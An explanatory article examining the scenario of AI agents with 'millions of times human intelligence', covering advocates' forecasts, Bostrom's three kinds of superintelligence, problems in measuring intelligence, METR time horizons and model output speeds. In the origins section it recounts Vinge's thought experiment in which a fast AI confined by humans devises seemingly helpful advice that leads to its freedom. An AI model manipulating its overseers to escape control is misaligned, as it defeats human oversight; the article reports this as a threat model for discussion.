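# AI agents with millions of times human intelligence, running in parallel: what the scenario assumes and how it is argued

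## What is claimed, and the premises behind it

Some writers describe future AI systems that think far faster than people, run as enormous numbers of simultaneous copies and never die. Popular accounts often shorten this to a phrase such as "millions of times human intelligence", which combines separate claims about speed, number, permanence and quality of thinking. The people who make these claims give different figures for each. No existing system fits the whole description. The scenario is a forecast or, for some advocates, only a claim about what physics allows.

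### The scenario in its advocates' words

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, in the book's online supplement, they write that physics allows for geniuses who think faster than us by a factor of tens of thousands, "if not millions or billions", who never eat or sleep, and who can "make copies of themselves and trade experiences". These advantages don't include any improvement in the quality of an AI's thinking.

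Only the lowest of those speeds comes with a calculation. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so transistors are at least ten million times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which would let a machine think 10,000 times faster than a person. By the same arithmetic, a millionfold speed-up would allow only about ten operations per spike, and a billionfold one would need faster hardware.

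The best-known numerical forecasts come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the outcome. In a Q&A accompanying his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that the "Singularity", a point at which technical progress outruns what unenhanced people can follow, would come in 2045. He wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". This number depends on the assumption that the power of information technology, measured for instance as computing per dollar, doubles about every year. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty.

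Kurzweil's figure has varied. In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, he forecast that people would "multiply human intelligence a billionfold" by the 2040s. He said "many millions fold" by 2045 on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, and "a millionfold by 2045" in a 2024 interview with the Observer, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in part. The quantity being multiplied also differs, because in 2005 he compared machines with the whole of humanity, while in the interviews he spoke of expanding human intelligence itself. He expects people to merge with their machines through tiny robots in the brain, so the enlarged mind in his version is partly human.

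Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives smaller numbers and a nearer date. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could then run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to picture 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. His speed figure varies. A few paragraphs after the definition, he describes AI systems as operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", but the imaginary country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

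Fortune (2026) described the essay as predicting that powerful AI may arrive within one to two years, though Amodei added that it could be considerably further out. In a later essay on AI and political institutions, he called the country of geniuses likely if scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are fitted formulas that link a model's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it.

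### Where the idea came from

The oldest argument of this kind rests on machines designing better machines, not on speed or copying. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use. Organism.earth's collection of Good's remarks does include one about speed, that computers would probably gain an advantage over the brain in pulse rate.

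The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), expected superhuman machines and saw them as a threat, but argued that people could use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against confinement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The millionfold figure appears in his thought experiment, in which a person is locked in a house with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. Vinge wrote that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to freedom.

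Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow, though most speculation concerned the weak kind. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

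In a short 2009 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, supplied the classification that later writers use. It puts Vinge's fast mind and better mind in separate categories and adds a third for very large groups.

### How one trained model runs as many copies

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, and the idea of copying an AI is easiest to understand with these models in mind. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model contains a great many stored numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the model on vast amounts of text and other tasks, gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and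 copying that file copies the model.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer uses the weights and the tokens so far to calculate the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. In ordinary use the weights do not change, so each running session, or instance, needs only access to them and a record of its own text. Thousands of instances can share one set of weights without interfering with one another, and an operator with more machines can load the same weights onto those too. Training a leading model occupies a very large cluster of computers for a long time, but a single instance needs only a small part of that cluster. This difference is the basis for Amodei's claim that the resources used for training would afterwards run millions of instances.

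Most of the scenario's claims concern agents. An agent is an instance that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, rather than answering one question and stopping.

A copy of an AI system can also start with what the original learned, whereas a human child inherits nothing its parents learned. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator can duplicate a system's memory state along with its program. They compare this to copying a person's lifetime of experience as well as their DNA. The operator can also halt an instance, store it and resume it later, perhaps on different hardware.

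### AGI, ASI and three ways of being superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. They chose groups as the standard for ASI partly to avoid disputes over whether a million cooperating instances are one system or many. A machine that matches human experts in every area but does not exceed them falls between the two levels. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because existing models already are.

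Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are different ways to exceed the human level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to how a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At a million times normal speed, it could complete a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Because the outside world would seem almost frozen to it, Bostrom expected such a mind to prefer digital work.

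A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many fields. Bostrom imagines "MegaEarth", a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If at least one in every ten billion people is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once.

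A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. Bostrom explains this by analogy with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do, but they cannot make long-term plans or use complex language because they lack the right mental machinery. A quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence roughly as ours surpasses theirs.

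Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two, and do so faster than people could build any of them starting from the present.

### The argument as numbered premises

No single author sets the whole case out in this order, but most versions draw on the same six premises.

1. People can build an AI system about as capable as a human being.
2. That system can run much faster than a person thinks.
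3. Its operators can copy it in great numbers and run the copies at the same time.
4. The copies persist indefinitely, and they share what they learn.
5. Many fast copies add up to far greater capability than any person or human organization has.
6. The growth of computing power continues, or feeds on itself as AI systems help to design better ones.

If all six premises hold, AI systems would come to exceed human abilities by a very large factor. Whether that would be dangerous depends on what such systems would do.

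The second premise usually rests on a comparison between electronics and neurons. Kurzweil, like Yudkowsky and Soares, makes this comparison. He says that connections between neurons handle about 200 transactions a second, at least a million times slower than electronic circuits. For the fourth premise, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that merge their databases at intervals, so that each copy gets whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Genewein and colleagues add that identical models could share what they learn more directly, by pooling the changes that learning makes to their weights.

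The large numbers come from the fifth premise. A million copies, each working at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of work in a year. Amodei's 50 million geniuses, working at the same speed, would do 500 million. Describing these totals as "millions of times human intelligence" requires treating an amount of work as an amount of intelligence.

The sixth premise has a plain version and a stronger one. In the plain version, hardware improves, companies buy more of it and algorithms waste less of it, as they have for years. Genewein and colleagues put the combined growth at about tenfold a year in effective compute, a measure that counts a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as a doubling of hardware. The stronger version is Good's loop. Bostrom expressed it as a ratio:

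*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. An AI that works on its own design adds to the optimization power, so its improvement accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as fast. Amodei believes this feedback loop has already started, because AI writes much of the code at Anthropic.

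### Which premises each author needs

Every version of the argument depends on the first premise, and some require more than it states. Good's requires a machine that surpasses the cleverest human designers, and Amodei's a model that outdoes Nobel laureates. Beyond that, Good needs only the loop in the sixth premise, because one ultraintelligent machine could start an intelligence explosion even if it worked no faster than its makers.

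Vinge's argument against confinement needs only the first two premises, because it involves a single fast AI. His wider forecast relies on both versions of the sixth, first the historical trend in hardware and then the creation of ever more intelligent successors on ever shorter timescales. Kurzweil relies on the sixth more heavily than anyone, along with a form of the fifth that equates more computing power with more intelligence. Separate copies matter little to his argument because he expects computers to merge into a connected web that includes human brains.

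Amodei's argument relies on the number of agents. His "country of geniuses" requires the third and fifth premises in full but only a modest version of the second, and his timeline depends on the sixth. His definition does not require the fourth, since a country of geniuses who forgot everything at the end of each task would still meet it.

Bostrom's case is the hardest to refute by denying a single premise, because it describes three forms of superintelligence and only one has to be achieved, since each could lead to the others. The first two premises lead to a speed superintelligence. The first, third and fifth lead to a collective one, and the fourth makes the collective easier to coordinate. A quality superintelligence could come from a better design, without great speed or numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly. They list speed, copying and shared experience together, but argue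 that a strong lead on "one or two dimensions" may be enough to give AI a decisive advantage, just as fairly small advantages gave the Spanish conquistadors one.

Genewein and colleagues use all six premises but draw the weakest conclusion, only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: scaling up existing methods, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. The route through collectives draws on the third, fourth and fifth premises, while scaling and recursive improvement correspond to the two versions of the sixth. They also list possible bottlenecks for each route and leave the size of these bottlenecks as an open research question.

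## Whether intelligence can be multiplied

"A million times human intelligence" is phrased like a measurement, such as "a million times the weight of a grain of rice". Multiples make sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as weight. So before asking how soon AI could reach a million times human intelligence, one has to specify what quantity is being multiplied.

### Ranks, intervals and ratios

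Scales of measurement differ in how much arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order. Finishing second does not mean that a runner took twice as long as the winner, and the gap between second and third could be a second or a minute.

On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the point where water freezes. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. Length and duration have ratio scales, and so does temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise from 283 to 293 kelvins, or less than 4 percent.

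IQ scores are calculated from ranks, not from amounts of intelligence. Test designers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank to a position on a bell curve. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, usually at 15. A person with a score of 130 did better than about 98 percent of the sample. If the designers had chosen an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same person would score 2, and somebody with an IQ of 115 would score 1. The first would then appear twice as intelligent as the second, whereas on the usual scale the ratio is 1.13. Because the ratio depends on the scale the designers choose, it can't show how many times as intelligent one person is as another.

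IQ also has an upper limit because it is based on rank. With about eight billion people alive, the rarest possible rank is one in eight billion, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A machine that beat everyone on every test would rank first, but its IQ would not measure how far ahead it was.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that skill at IQ test puzzles may go along with wider abilities in people, but that this is a correlation within one species. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but this alone doesn't establish human-level general ability.

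### A formula for intelligence, and its ceiling

A more ambitious approach is to define intelligence for any possible agent and to calculate a score from the definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried this. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

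*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E*

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the intelligence score, and Σ stands for a sum. The other symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
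- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of program, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a twenty-bit description about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence deserves the most belief.

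In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". An agent that keeps statistics only on single actions can't discover this, so it scores lower than one that keeps track of its last two actions. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, does badly under the formula. It would get a very high reward at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has little weight because it takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that tallies which actions have brought rewards.

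No agent can score above 1, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. If people scored 0.2, nothing could exceed five times the human level. A machine could reach a million times the human score only if people scored less than one millionth. Nobody knows what people would score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for computing K, and Legg and Hutter wrote that it was hard to know how well people would do in complex environments without experiments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, would get the highest score, but no computer could run it.

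The bottom of the scale is also awkward, because no agent can score exactly zero. Some environments give a reward whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. With those weights, the best possible agent is less than twice as intelligent as the random one.

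Speed does not affect the score, because the agent and the environment take turns and π specifies only how the agent's next action depends on past events. A machine that chose the same actions a million times faster would get the same score. The formula therefore measures something like Bostrom's quality of thinking, and his speed superintelligence would score no higher than the human mind it copied.

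The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter relied on a well-known theorem that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That change is negligible for the complexity of a long string, but the intelligence formula puts K in an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. It is therefore possible to choose a machine on which one favoured environment has a short program and every other needs ten more bits, which makes the favoured environment dominate the sum.

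Leike and Hutter describe a simple environment where the agent's first action leads either to the highest reward forever or to no reward forever. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Using similar constructions, they prove that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

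Leike and Hutter accept that these rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one to replace them. They cite Markus Müller's attempt to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, and his method turned out to have no solution. Without an agreed machine, ratios between scores mean very little, because changing the machine can make one agent score a thousand times as high as another or only a thousandth as high.

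*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, uses the score more cautiously. It adopts the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum extending well above the human level, but states that it doesn't use the score literally.

### Quantities that do multiply

Some quantities related to intelligence, such as speed and output, do have a true zero. If a person needs ten hours to write a report and a machine produces an equally good one in an hour, the machine is ten times as fast at that task. Output per day, such as pages translated or software faults repaired, can be compared in the same way. Both comparisons require work of equal quality and apply to a particular task. A pocket calculator does long division thousands of times faster than a person, but people don't consider it thousands of times as intelligent.

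Competitive games offer another ratio, the odds of winning. In chess's Elo rating system, each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's predicted odds by ten, so odds of a million to one would take a lead of 2,400 points. This is a real multiple, but it is hard to read as a multiple of thinking ability. Chess engines dominate people partly because they find better moves and largely because they hardly ever make a clear mistake, and a player who never errs can have enormous odds without having vastly better ideas. The measure also doesn't apply to most work outside games, which has no opponent to beat.

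The size of the human group that a system can match is a measure closer to the scenario. Genewein and colleagues use it to make their definition of ASI more concrete. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The date keeps the standard fixed, because people with unlimited access to new technology could meet any standard by building an ASI and giving it the problem.

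Their threshold comes close to the popular phrase "millions of times human intelligence". Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 expert-years, and the system would have to do better within about a year. With 100,000 experts, the total would be a million expert-years. But these figures measure expert labour on one problem, and they depend on how well that problem suits a large group. A million people can dig a longer ditch than one person can, but they can't run 100 metres faster than their fastest member. If a task is like the sprint, no group is large enough to match a better performer, so there is no multiple to calculate.

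Genewein and colleagues compare artificial superintelligence with the best that people could achieve under any arrangement, whether one outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size. A system either passes this threshold or doesn't, so the comparison doesn't measure how many times as intelligent it is. They also observe that running more instances of a system leaves the intelligence of each unchanged, though the collective may be far more capable.

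### A million times METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress in units that can be multiplied comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success is 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

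Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They find that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months.

A million times 27 hours is 27 million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 13,500 work-years, or what 1,350 people would do in a decade. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about six years, from November 2026 to late 2032.

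This extrapolation assumes twenty more doublings at the same rate, but the horizon has doubled fewer than five times since March 2025, when it was about an hour. METR could not check the result, because the measure depends on timing people, and nobody can time a person on a 13,500-year task. Only organisations do jobs of that size, and the time an organisation takes depends on how it divides the work.

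Evidence also suggests that the trend describes some kinds of work much better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tests of judgment from the same METR update. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

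In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks, with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay the trend by only about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. If that continues, the six-year calculation fails for real research work, even if benchmark horizons keep growing on trend.

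The benchmark trend holds up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

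Even an exact time horizon would not measure how much ability an AI has. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes of horizon were units of ability, that update would have added more ability than the whole history of AI before it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. It uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

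There is also no human horizon to divide a model's horizon by. A researcher who spends five years on a doctorate completes a task of about 10,000 hours, which is 370 times the best model's horizon of 27 hours, but this doesn't show that the researcher is 370 times as able as the model. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. Multiplying 27 hours by a million gives a million times the horizon of a 2026 model, which can't be converted into a multiple of human ability.

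### Intelligence as many abilities

Some critics think no better measure will ever be found, because intelligence is not one thing. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017. He argues that there is no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and other animals by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary independently, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

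Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialised minds at each particular thing. Different machines can beat people at running, lifting and precision cutting, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of artificial minds.

Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that adding each level to a mind's hierarchy takes exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels accumulate one at a time. This fits poorly with his talk of multiplying intelligence a billionfold. If each level took ten times as much computing as the last, a billion times the computing would add nine levels.

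Parts of Kelly's case are now out of date. In 2017 he found no sign that AI performance was doubling at regular intervals. METR's time horizons now do, though they measure only the length of tasks AI can complete. The argument from trade-offs also looks weaker. Genewein and colleagues list achievements of recent frontier models, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. But a computer can check much of the work in these fields, so the achievements don't show that one design can excel at everything.

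Research on people gives the single scale some support. Legg and Hutter recount the psychologist Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. AI models show a similar pattern across benchmarks. But abilities that tend to go together in people may not go together in machines. A model that can prove difficult theorems may be unable to count the objects in a picture, which nearly anyone who can prove such theorems can do.

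Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as people do and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few people would make. For example, some image-recognition systems misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such errors don't prove the systems unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove people unintelligent. They also don't think that brilliance at one task proves broad ability.

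Their argument against a single scale defines intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. There are countless goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to weight them. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give a very different score. Leike and Hutter proved a version of this for Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula.

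How much better a machine is than a person overall can depend heavily on how its scores on different tasks are combined. Suppose a machine is a million times as good as a person at one task and half as good at another, assuming both tasks allow such ratios. By the ordinary average, the machine is about 500,000 times as good as a person. By the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, it is about 700 times as good. If the work requires both tasks and the weaker one limits the result, the machine is half as good.

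Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless one can rank minds in a single order. But a ranking would only allow one to say that each new system was more intelligent than the last. Exponential growth also requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero.

### Being better without a number

These objections rule out a single multiplier, but not a system that surpasses people. Kelly's animals are hard to rank because each is best at something. But a system that is better than the best person at every task on some list ranks above people under any reasonable way of averaging the results, so nobody has to agree on the weights.

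This reply works only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can be at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by judging ASI only on tasks and domains of human interest. They also require superiority on only "virtually all" of them and accept that progress may be uneven. This looser requirement brings back a little of the problem with weights, since people may disagree about whether a system's remaining weaknesses are trivial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such weaknesses will probably persist. A system that outperformed a research institute at nearly everything but misread some pictures would still be a superintelligence for most purposes.

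Another objection accepts the large numbers but disputes the word "super". On this view, faster processing, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge and simultaneous copies are all improvements in equipment. An AI with these advantages uses better resources to carry out the same mental operations as a person, so it is wrong to call it a higher kind of mind. Even if this is right, an AI with an ordinary flaw in its goals could still do great damage if it controlled a power grid and acted within milliseconds.

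The objection is fair to much of the scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves set quality aside when they list speed, copying and shared experience. Its weaker part is the claim that better equipment could never take a mind beyond human understanding, since an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. But people don't have unlimited time, so nobody will ever understand a proof that would take ten thousand years to read, even if it is understandable in principle. Kelly makes a similar point about computers, which would all be equivalent with infinite memory and time but differ greatly in practice because they have neither.

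Equipment is also the part of the scenario that can be counted. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 is a multiple of speed, and Amodei's 50 million is a number of workers. Both are meaningful and can be tested against evidence. Kurzweil's billion makes sense as a ratio of computing power, which is how he derived it, but not as a multiple of intelligence. The most serious of these claims, that an AI could outperform any human organisation at nearly every task, is also meaningful but has no multiplier.

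## How much faster than a person an AI can think

Speed is the easiest part of the scenario to quantify. The figure of a million or more comes from comparing the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain.

### Neurons and transistors

In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor that runs at two billion cycles a second. The ratio is ten million, the same as Yudkowsky and Soares get. Electronic systems can also send signals at the speed of light, which is 2.5 million times the 120 metres a second that nerve fibres reach at most. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, but an electronic system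 could be the size of a dwarf planet.

These ratios compare components and leave out how much a whole brain does at each step. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, all working at once. A single 2-gigahertz processor that simulated them in turn, spending just one cycle on each, would need 50 seconds to update the whole brain once. At 200 hertz, the brain does this in five milliseconds, so the processor would run 10,000 times slower than the brain despite a clock that is ten million times faster. Real chips make up for this by doing many calculations per cycle, and data centres use many chips. The machine's speed of thought therefore depends not only on clock speed but also on how many calculations a thought requires, how many of them can happen at once and how fast data can move between chips.

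Bostrom draws a narrower conclusion from the same figures. Because neurons are slow, anything a person does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. A processor can do billions in that time. Many important algorithms are long chains of steps that can't be done in parallel, and on those the computer's advantage is enormous. AI agents already benefit from this when they write and run an ordinary program, but the rest of their thinking is limited to the speed of the model.

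### Why a model writes one token at a time

A large language model arranges its weights in layers, often around a hundred. To produce a token, the computer combines the numbers that represent the text with the first layer's weights, passes the results to the second layer, and so on to the last. Each layer can't start until the previous one finishes, and the next token can't start until the current one is done, because the model needs it as part of its input. The number of steps that must run one after another is called serial depth. A thousand-token answer from a hundred-layer model has a serial depth of at least 100,000 layer calculations.

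Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post for the chipmaker Cerebras, explains that memory, rather than arithmetic, usually limits the speed of large models on graphics processors (GPUs), the standard chips for AI. The weights are stored outside the processor, which must load them again for each new token. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token, but these active weights can still number in the tens of billions.

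Suppose a model has 50 billion active weights and stores each in one byte. A chip whose memory supplies eight trillion bytes a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, takes about six milliseconds to read them for each token, so it can't write more than about 160 tokens a second for any one user, however fast it calculates. Eight such chips could each read an eighth of the weights in under a millisecond, but they would have to exchange results at every layer, and each exchange adds a delay.

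Operators reduce the reading needed per token by serving many instances together. A chip can read a set of weights once and use it to calculate the next token in dozens of separate conversations. This raises the chip's total output without making any single instance faster.

An AI reads a prompt faster than it writes a reply, because all the prompt's tokens already exist and the computer can process them together in each layer. Its speed advantage over people is therefore larger when it reads a long document than when it reasons about the document step by step.

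### Output speeds in 2026

People speak at about 150 words a minute, a little over 3 tokens a second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 102 tokens a second in September 2026, about 34 times the speed of speech, and Grok 4.5 at 60, about 20 times. By this measure, ordinary commercial models are already within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed.

Customers can also get faster versions. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service running GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, about 250 times as fast as speech. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times its standard speed, though it is about seven times the standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured. The service uses Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, which avoids fetching the model's weights from separate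 memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks processors with separate memory can't match such chips' highest speeds. GPUs have improved too. Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, runs on Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed.

In May 2026, Cerebras reported 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Artificial Analysis called this the fastest result it had measured for a model of that size. Smaller models run faster. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, cites Cerebras's figure of over 4,400 tokens a second for its new CS-4 system on a model with 120 billion weights. Taalas, which AMD agreed to buy in August, goes further by building the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. Nexithon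 Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives the chip's speed as 16,960 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times as fast as speech. But the model it runs, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024 and has only eight billion weights, and anything beyond a small adjustment to it requires a new chip.

Faster tokens don't speed up every part of a job equally. Er tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional office work, and found that Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times faster than the standard version. If the tokens came 14 times faster and nothing else changed, then other steps, such as running tools, took about 12 percent of the original time, and even infinitely fast tokens would make the work less than nine times faster. Nakamura gives the example of a driver fault that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, traced with the help of AI. The fix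 was a single line, but finding it took 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts of the operating system, and faster tokens would not have shortened the restarts.

Differences in writing speed can also overstate how much faster one model completes a task than another. According to Er, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but completed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, only seven times as fast.

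### The millionfold case

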